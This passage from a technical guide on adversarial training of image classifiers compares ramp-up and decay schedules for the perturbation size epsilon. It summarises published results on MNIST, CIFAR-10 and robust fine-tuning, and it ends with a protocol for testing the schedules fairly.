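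A slow decline in PGD accuracy on held-out images has a different cause, robust overfitting, in which PGD accuracy stays high on the training images. De Jorge and colleagues saw this, without any collapse, when they trained N-FGSM on a longer schedule. Logging PGD accuracy on a sample of training images as well makes robust overfitting easy to tell apart from a collapse.

The final choice of weights should also depend on PGD accuracy. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used the error on FGSM validation images to decide when to stop training. If the network collapses, this rule can select the worst weights of the run, because accuracy under FGSM is often highest after the collapse. Saving a checkpoint every epoch and keeping the one with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images avoids this, and leaves sound weights to return to if a later epoch fails.

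## Raising or lowering epsilon during training

An epsilon schedule is a rule for changing epsilon during adversarial training. A ramp-up starts with a small epsilon and raises it, while a decay starts with a large one and lowers it. Training has succeeded with a ramp-up in some cases where it failed at a large fixed epsilon. Ramp-ups have usually added little robustness when training at a fixed epsilon already works. Hardly anyone has tested decay, so arguments for or against it rely mainly on theory and on experiments with ramp-ups.

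### Linear, cosine and stepwise schedules

Let p be the share of training completed, from 0 to 1, and let "high" and "low" be the largest and smallest epsilon in the schedule. The three common shapes are:

| Shape | Decay | Ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | high − (high − low) × p | low + (high − low) × p |
| Cosine | low + (high − low) × (1 + cos(πp)) / 2 | low + (high − low) × (1 − cos(πp)) / 2 |
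| Stepwise, k equal stages | high − (high − low) × s / (k − 1) | low + (high − low) × s / (k − 1) |

In the stepwise formulas, s is the number of stages already completed, from 0 in the first stage to k − 1 in the last. The next table gives the results of all six formulas, in brightness levels, for a range from 2/255 to 8/255, with four stages for the stepwise versions.

| Training completed | Linear decay | Cosine decay | Stepwise decay | Linear ramp-up | Cosine ramp-up | Stepwise ramp-up |
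|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A cosine schedule changes slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle. All six schedules have the same average epsilon, 5/255. Most published ramp-ups have a higher average because they reach the target epsilon well before training ends and then stay there.

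The training code should update epsilon at every batch or epoch and use the new value in the attack. FGSM needs no other adjustment, but PGD's step size has to change with epsilon, as it does in a sweep. A step of 2/255 suits an epsilon of 8/255, but when epsilon is 1/255, a single step of that size can cross the whole allowed range.

### What becomes easier when epsilon falls

If epsilon drops from 8/255 to 4/255 while the weights stay fixed, the highest loss an attacker can reach falls or stays the same, because every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. For the same reason, a classifier that withstands every perturbation within 8/255 also withstands every perturbation within 4/255. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) state this second result for linear classifiers in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, but the argument holds for any classifier.

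The 784-input linear classifier shows how large the effect can be. An attack lowers its score for the true class by 15.68 × epsilon, so for an image with a clean margin of 2, meaning a score of 2 in favour of the true class, the worst-case loss is:

loss = log(1 + exp(15.68 × epsilon − 2))

The loss is 2.77 at an epsilon of 0.3, 1.41 at 0.2, 0.50 at 0.1 and 0.13 at 0. The predicted label is wrong when epsilon is above about 0.128 and right below that. Lowering epsilon from 0.3 to 0 cuts the loss by 95%, although the classifier has learned nothing.

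If epsilon decays during training, accuracy under attack at the current epsilon rises even if the weights never change, which makes the training curve look like progress. During a ramp-up, the same measure can fall while the network improves. Held-out accuracy therefore needs to be measured at a test epsilon that stays the same throughout training.

Lowering epsilon can't raise a network's worst-case loss, but it can make the FGSM images harder to classify, because FGSM doesn't always find the worst case. After catastrophic overfitting, a network can resist FGSM at one epsilon and fail at a smaller one.

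Any claim about difficulty also has to specify the task. A smaller epsilon makes it easier to label the image correctly but harder to detect whether someone has perturbed it. It also makes it easier for the attacker to find the worst perturbation. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that this search becomes more concave within a smaller limit, which means that it has fewer suboptimal local maxima to get stuck on.

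In a simple model, detection quickly becomes harder as epsilon shrinks. The model has 784 pixel values that vary independently around known averages with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the detector knows the exact signs an attack would use. Half of the images carry the perturbation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best possible detector is right 96% of the time at 8/255, 67% at 2/255 and 59% at 1/255. These percentages are only illustrative, because pixels in real images are not independent. In Redgrave and Czajka's bird survey, human viewers also found smaller perturbations harder to detect.

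### What decay gives up

A decay ends with a small epsilon, and the loss at a small epsilon does not reward withstanding a larger one. Two linear classifiers illustrate this on the same image. Classifier A, the 784-input example, has weights with an L1 norm of 15.68 and a clean margin of 2. Classifier B has weights with an L1 norm of 2 and a clean margin of 0.632.

| Epsilon | Worst-case loss of A | Worst-case loss of B |
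|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

B labels the image correctly at all four values, while A fails at 0.2 and 0.3. Training at 0.3 therefore favours B. At 0.1 the two losses are equal, and below 0.1 training favours A. A decay from 0.3 to 0 would first push the weights towards B, the robust classifier, and then away from it. How far the weights move back depends on the learning rate and the time spent at small epsilon values, so some robustness might survive.

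Decay's other drawback is that it presents the hardest images while the weights are still random, when a large epsilon can prevent the network from learning at all. In the linear example, suppose that training can only multiply all of A's weights by a common factor. At an epsilon of 0.1 the worst-case margin is 0.432, so larger weights increase it and lower the loss. At 0.2 the margin is −1.136, so larger weights lower it further and raise the loss. The best factor is then zero, which lowers the loss from 1.41 to 0.69 but gives every image the same score, whether or not it is perturbed.

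### Liu and colleagues on large epsilon values

The first theorem of Liu and colleagues generalises this example to linear classifiers with three or more classes. For some directions of the weights, the best factor is zero, and they prove that the set of these directions never shrinks as epsilon increases. When epsilon is above some threshold, the set includes every direction, so all-zero weights are optimal.

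Such a threshold exists because the attacker can turn an image completely black once epsilon reaches the value of its brightest pixel. A linear classifier without a constant term then gives every class a score of zero, so its loss with K classes is log K. All-zero weights always have this loss, so no other weights can have a lower worst-case loss on that image.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked the first 2,000 batches of training on CIFAR-10. With a large epsilon, the gradients for the weights were small, the weights moved slowly from their random starting values, and the training error fell slowly. Very narrow networks can also get stuck permanently. If every unit in one ReLU layer outputs zero for all training images, no gradient passes through that layer and the network becomes a constant classifier.

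Their second theorem concerns the end of training. A tiny change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump to a different corner of the allowed range, up to 2 × epsilon away, and the gradient for the weights then jumps too. Their bound on this is:

change in the gradient ≤ A × change in the weights + 2 × epsilon × B

A describes how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and B describes how fast it changes with the pixels. Because the pixel term doesn't shrink as the weights settle, training may never reach a point where the gradient is zero. For long runs with a suitably small constant step size, the theorem limits how often the gradient can exceed γ × epsilon × B. The published limit is 4 / (γ² − 2γ + 4), but the last step of the proof has an algebra mistake. Rearranging the preceding inequality correctly gives 4 / (γ − 2)², which is informative only when γ is above 4.

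The corrected upper limit on the gradients still loosens as epsilon grows, but an upper limit can't show that the gradients are large, so the measurements matter more here. In the last 2,000 batches on CIFAR-10, the gradients were almost zero when training without an attack, and larger at larger training epsilons. With a larger epsilon, the final weights also lay in a sharper valley of the loss, where a small step in a bad direction raised the loss more.

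Together, these results favour a ramp-up over a decay. Starting with a small epsilon helps a network with random weights start learning, but a ramp-up ends at the full epsilon, so the rougher loss at the end of training remains a problem.

### Ramp-ups on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues tested linear and cosine schedules that increase epsilon from zero. They set the maximum in the schedule's formula above the target and capped epsilon at the target. On CIFAR-10 the maximum was 16/255 and the target was 8/255, so epsilon reached the target halfway through the schedule and then stayed there.

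They also tried a periodic version, which restarts the learning rate and epsilon after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. It saves the network at the end of each of the three periods and combines the predictions of the three saved networks. They evaluated every classifier with four versions of PGD and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by the lowest of the five accuracies under attack.

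| Data and network | Test epsilon | Constant epsilon | Cosine ramp-up | Linear ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.4 | 98.44% / 80.42% | 98.92% / 83.22% | 98.94% / 82.95% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 8/255 | 71.75% / 41.35% | 74.94% / 41.12% | 76.44% / 41.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 8/255 | 81.38% / 42.74% | 81.57% / 43.84% | 81.45% / 44.31% |
| CIFAR-10, three VGGs | 8/255 | 71.67% / 43.44% | 76.09% / 44.20% | 78.12% / 44.37% |
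| CIFAR-10, three ResNet18s | 8/255 | 79.00% / 49.02% | 80.10% / 49.46% | 79.74% / 49.32% |

For a single ResNet18, the linear ramp-up added 1.6 percentage points of robust accuracy and left clean accuracy unchanged. For a single VGG, it added 4.7 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. The VGG with a cosine ramp-up did slightly worse than with a constant epsilon under one of the PGD attacks, although Liu and colleagues conclude that both ramp-ups beat a constant epsilon in all cases.

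Most of the robustness gained by the periodic version comes from combining three networks. With a constant epsilon, going from one ResNet18 to three raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points, and ramping up epsilon added less than half a point. Classifying an image with three networks takes three times the computation, although training takes no more than before.

The MNIST figures need some caution because an epsilon of 0.4 is close to 0.5, at which an attack can turn every digit the same grey. Square Attack also did more damage on MNIST than any of the PGD attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. But the ramp-up's benefit doesn't depend on the PGD results, because it was 2.5 to 2.8 points under Square Attack.

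On MNIST, ramp-ups also worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant epsilon did. They sped up training when the learning rate was low and kept it from diverging when the rate was high. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs, with epsilon held constant, did not have the same effect. Networks a quarter or an eighth of the usual width failed to train with a constant epsilon of 0.4, but still gave competitive results with both ramp-ups.

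### A failure at 24/255 that a ramp-up repairs

Raising epsilon during training has the clearest benefit when epsilon is too large for ordinary adversarial training. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, either at a fixed epsilon or with epsilon rising linearly from zero over 50 epochs. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 320 attacks, including perturbations computed on their other networks.

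| Training epsilon | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Accuracy at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, fixed | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| 8/255, ramp-up | 85.63% | 46.19% | 12.22% | 1.48% |
| 16/255, fixed | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| 16/255, ramp-up | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% |
| 24/255, fixed | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| 24/255, ramp-up | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

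The network trained at a fixed epsilon of 24/255 is close to a constant classifier, which would score 10% at every epsilon. Ramping epsilon up to 24/255 during training produced a working network. However, the two networks have practically the same accuracy at 24/255, so the ramp-up did not produce useful robustness at the target epsilon.

Someone who needs protection at 8/255 would also do better with a smaller target epsilon. The ramp-up to 16/255 gave 47.00% accuracy at 8/255, with much higher clean accuracy. At a training epsilon of 8/255, the fixed and ramp-up networks differ by half a percentage point or less in every column.

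Ding and colleagues explain the failure by comparing epsilon with the distance from each training image to the decision boundary. If epsilon is smaller than this distance, each successful training step raises a lower bound on the distance. If epsilon is larger, the step raises only an upper bound, and the distance may not grow. At the start of training most distances are close to zero, so a fixed epsilon of 24/255 is far too large for nearly every image, while a ramp-up starts epsilon near zero. The proof uses a different loss from the usual cross-entropy, but the results at 24/255 fit the explanation well.

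By the same reasoning, a model trained with an epsilon that decays from 24/255 would probably make little progress until epsilon had fallen to a manageable level, leaving fewer epochs for learning. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

### Fine-tuning networks that already have trained weights

A related problem arises when a pretrained network has to learn new classes. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained six pretrained networks on five photograph collections. Their schedule starts epsilon at zero, raises it linearly and holds it at the target for the final epochs. The table shows their results for Swin, a vision transformer, with a target and test epsilon of 4/255.

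| Photographs | Fixed epsilon, clean | Ramp-up, clean | Fixed epsilon, under attack | Ramp-up, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.70% | 73.80% | 4.80% | 32.00% |
| Caltech (varied objects) | 79.97% | 85.43% | 57.16% | 56.39% |
| Cars | 60.20% | 84.70% | 29.70% | 43.20% |
| Cub (birds) | 72.25% | 82.29% | 41.87% | 41.61% |
| Dogs | 61.89% | 72.70% | 26.89% | 24.32% |

Fixed-epsilon training barely worked on Aircraft, where the classes look very similar, and ramping up epsilon greatly improved the results. On Dogs, fixed-epsilon training worked, and the ramp-up raised clean accuracy by 10.8 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points.

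The other networks show the same split. At 4/255, clean accuracy was higher with the ramp-up in all 30 combinations of network and collection. Robust accuracy was higher in 21 and lower in nine, by at most 5.3 points. In all nine, the fixed-epsilon network already had clean accuracy above 56%.

Ngnawé and colleagues trace the failures to a delay in learning. Without an attack, the networks began to learn the new classes in the first epoch. With epsilon fixed at 4/255, they began at about epoch 10 on Caltech, epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The length of this delay correlated above 0.9 with the loss of clean accuracy. This doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss, since a difficult task could produce both, but starting epsilon at zero removed both problems.

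The paper also recommends measuring expected robustness, the average accuracy over all epsilon values from zero to the target. Expected robustness was higher with the ramp-up in all 30 combinations, including those where robust accuracy at 4/255 fell. On Dogs it rose from 44.17% to 48.50%, because the gain in clean accuracy outweighed the loss under the full attack. Accuracy at the target itself is therefore the better measure for an evaluator who cares mainly about the largest perturbation.

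### Experiments in which a ramp-up did not help

Raising epsilon gradually does not always work. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, raised epsilon by 0.01 per epoch on MNIST and proposed stopping when the training loss suddenly jumped. On CIFAR-10 they tried several schedules, including linear and exponential ones, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. They give no figures for this, so it is hard to compare with the small gains that Liu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

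The network design may explain some of the disagreement. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, Pang and co-authors found in 2021 that a linear ramp-up of epsilon brought limited gains on ResNets, while Debenedetti and co-authors found in 2023 that it improved both clean and robust accuracy on vision transformers.

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find unusual events in surveillance footage, such as fights or road accidents. They compared a fixed epsilon of 0.5/255 with a linear ramp-up from 0.1/255 to 2/255, and measured the probability that an unusual frame receives a higher anomaly score than a normal one (guessing gives 50%). Under PGD, the fixed-epsilon network scored 77.2%, 87.1% and 76.2% on three video collections, while the ramp-up network scored 73.0%, 86.5% and 75.9%. They conclude that the ramp-up brings no significant improvement. This result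 is weaker evidence about ramping up than it first appears, because the two networks also differed in the largest epsilon used in training.

But the ramp-up network's target epsilon was four times as large as the other network's. In a separate test on the second collection, training at a fixed 2/255 was unstable, and the network scored only 23.9% under attack even with the true label for every frame. The ramp-up network also finished at 2/255 and scored 86.5%, although some of its labels were another model's guesses. The difference in labels prevents an exact comparison, but the results look more like those at 24/255 on CIFAR-10, where a ramp-up rescued training, than like evidence against ramp-ups.

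### The missing tests of epsilon decay

Published experiments that lower epsilon over the course of training and compare the result with a fixed epsilon are very hard to find. Several papers use words such as "annealing", "curriculum" or "decay" for something else:

- *Amata* (2020) describes its method as annealing. The attack begins with a few large steps and later takes more, smaller ones, while epsilon stays constant.
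- *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) begins with unmodified images and then increases the number of PGD steps from one lesson to the next.
- *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) lowers a threshold that allows the attack to skip calculations. As the threshold decays, the attack becomes more accurate and stronger, which is the opposite of an epsilon decay.
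- *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) lowers a setting that appears to control how many pixels the attack may change. This comes closest to a decay, but it restricts where the perturbation falls, not how far each pixel can move.

The method of Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, does shrink epsilon, but according to an image's position instead of the training epoch. It blends two training images, with a share λ of the first and 1 − λ of the second, and protects a region around the blend whose size is:

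epsilon' = |2λ − 1| × epsilon

A 90/10 blend gets 0.8 × epsilon and an equal blend gets zero, because a point halfway between a cat and a dog doesn't need protection against large perturbations, and demanding it would disrupt training. The formula stays the same throughout training, so the results aren't evidence about decaying epsilon over time. SHIELD does change a different setting during training, the balance between the clean and worst-case losses.

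In Liu and colleagues' periodic schedule, epsilon twice drops suddenly from 8/255 back to zero. They save a network only after epsilon has risen to 8/255 again, so their results don't show how much robustness was lost after each drop.

The one plausible argument for lowering epsilon during training is that, if the final test uses a small epsilon, the last epochs match the test and might recover clean accuracy lost in earlier epochs. But training at the small epsilon from the start would also match the test, and it would avoid the difficult opening phase. Lowering epsilon is worth doing only if it works better than this simpler option.

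### Choosing epsilon for each image

A schedule gives every image the same epsilon at a given time, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Ding and colleagues instead estimate the distance to the boundary for each correctly classified image. They run PGD, search along its direction for the point where the label changes, and train on the image at that point if it lies within a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 32/255, clean accuracy was 84.36% and accuracy at 8/255 was 47.18%, close to the results of training at a fixed 8/255, but accuracy at 16/255 was 18.91% instead of 12.33%. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses a simpler search, which multiplies epsilon by a constant factor until the attack succeeds or epsilon reaches a maximum. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024)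 combines per-image adjustment with a schedule that raises the upper limit for all images linearly from 0 to 8/255. Searching for a separate epsilon for each image takes extra computation, which a comparison with an ordinary schedule has to take into account.

### Choosing a schedule

A fixed epsilon is the best first choice when training a network from random weights with a moderate target, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If clean accuracy on held-out images rises well above chance in the first few epochs, a ramp-up is optional and will probably change robust accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points. If accuracy stays near chance, a linear ramp-up from zero is the first remedy to try. It should reach the target early enough that a substantial part of training is spent at that value, as when Liu and colleagues trained for half their epochs at 8/255.

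For fine-tuning a network that has never had adversarial training, it makes sense to try a ramp-up first, with a few epochs at zero epsilon so that the network can learn the new classes. If training with a fixed epsilon also succeeds, the choice depends on whether clean accuracy or accuracy at the full epsilon matters more.

Epsilon can also be raised according to results instead of on a fixed schedule. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes a method for reinforcement learning agents that works through a list of increasing epsilon values, starting each stage from the best model so far and skipping any value that the model already withstands. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be to raise epsilon only once accuracy on held-out images under PGD attack at the current value passes a threshold. The threshold must be achievable,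 because at a large epsilon even a good network may never reach 50%.

Lowering epsilon during training is still experimental. It is even riskier with FGSM training, because the schedule starts at a large epsilon, where catastrophic overfitting is more likely, and it is unknown whether a network that overfits this way early on would recover as epsilon fell.

### A fair test of rising and falling schedules

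Comparing a decay with only one fixed epsilon can be misleading, because the two runs may have different average epsilons. With their SORA method, Teymourian and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 79.90% at a fixed epsilon of 8/255, 72.18% at 12/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. A linear decay from 16/255 to 8/255 averages 12/255, so it could beat the fixed 16/255 run by four or five points of clean accuracy even if the order of the epsilon values made no difference. The following test separates the effect of the order from that of the average.

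1. Use the same network, data and attack for every run, and give each run the same total number of forward and backward passes. Equal epochs are not always enough. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues set the number of PGD steps to epsilon/0.01 + 10, which is 50 steps at 0.4 but only 10 at zero. If the step count follows the schedule, a ramp-up is cheaper per epoch.
2. Train one network with a ramp-up, one with the matching decay and one with the same epsilon values in random order.
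3. Add fixed-epsilon runs at the lowest, average and highest values in the schedule.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for each run. Most training lowers the learning rate over time, so a decay combines large perturbations with large weight updates, and a ramp-up combines them with small ones. Repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate shows whether this pairing explains the result.
5. Select the checkpoint from each run by its PGD accuracy on held-out images at one epsilon, chosen in advance and identical for all runs.
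6. Test every network at the same values, such as 0, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255, using AutoAttack or another strong set of attacks. Testing each network at its own final epsilon would give the decay an easier exam.
7. Repeat every run with at least three random seeds and report each result, since an average can hide a run that collapsed.

The random-order run is the most informative comparison. If its accuracy curve matches those of the ramp-up and the decay, only the mix of epsilon values matters, and a schedule has no advantage over drawing epsilon at random for each batch. If the decay does better than the random order but worse than the fixed run at the lowest epsilon, decreasing epsilon helps, but not enough to justify starting high. A decay is worth using only if it beats all three fixed runs by more than the variation between seeds at the test values that matter.
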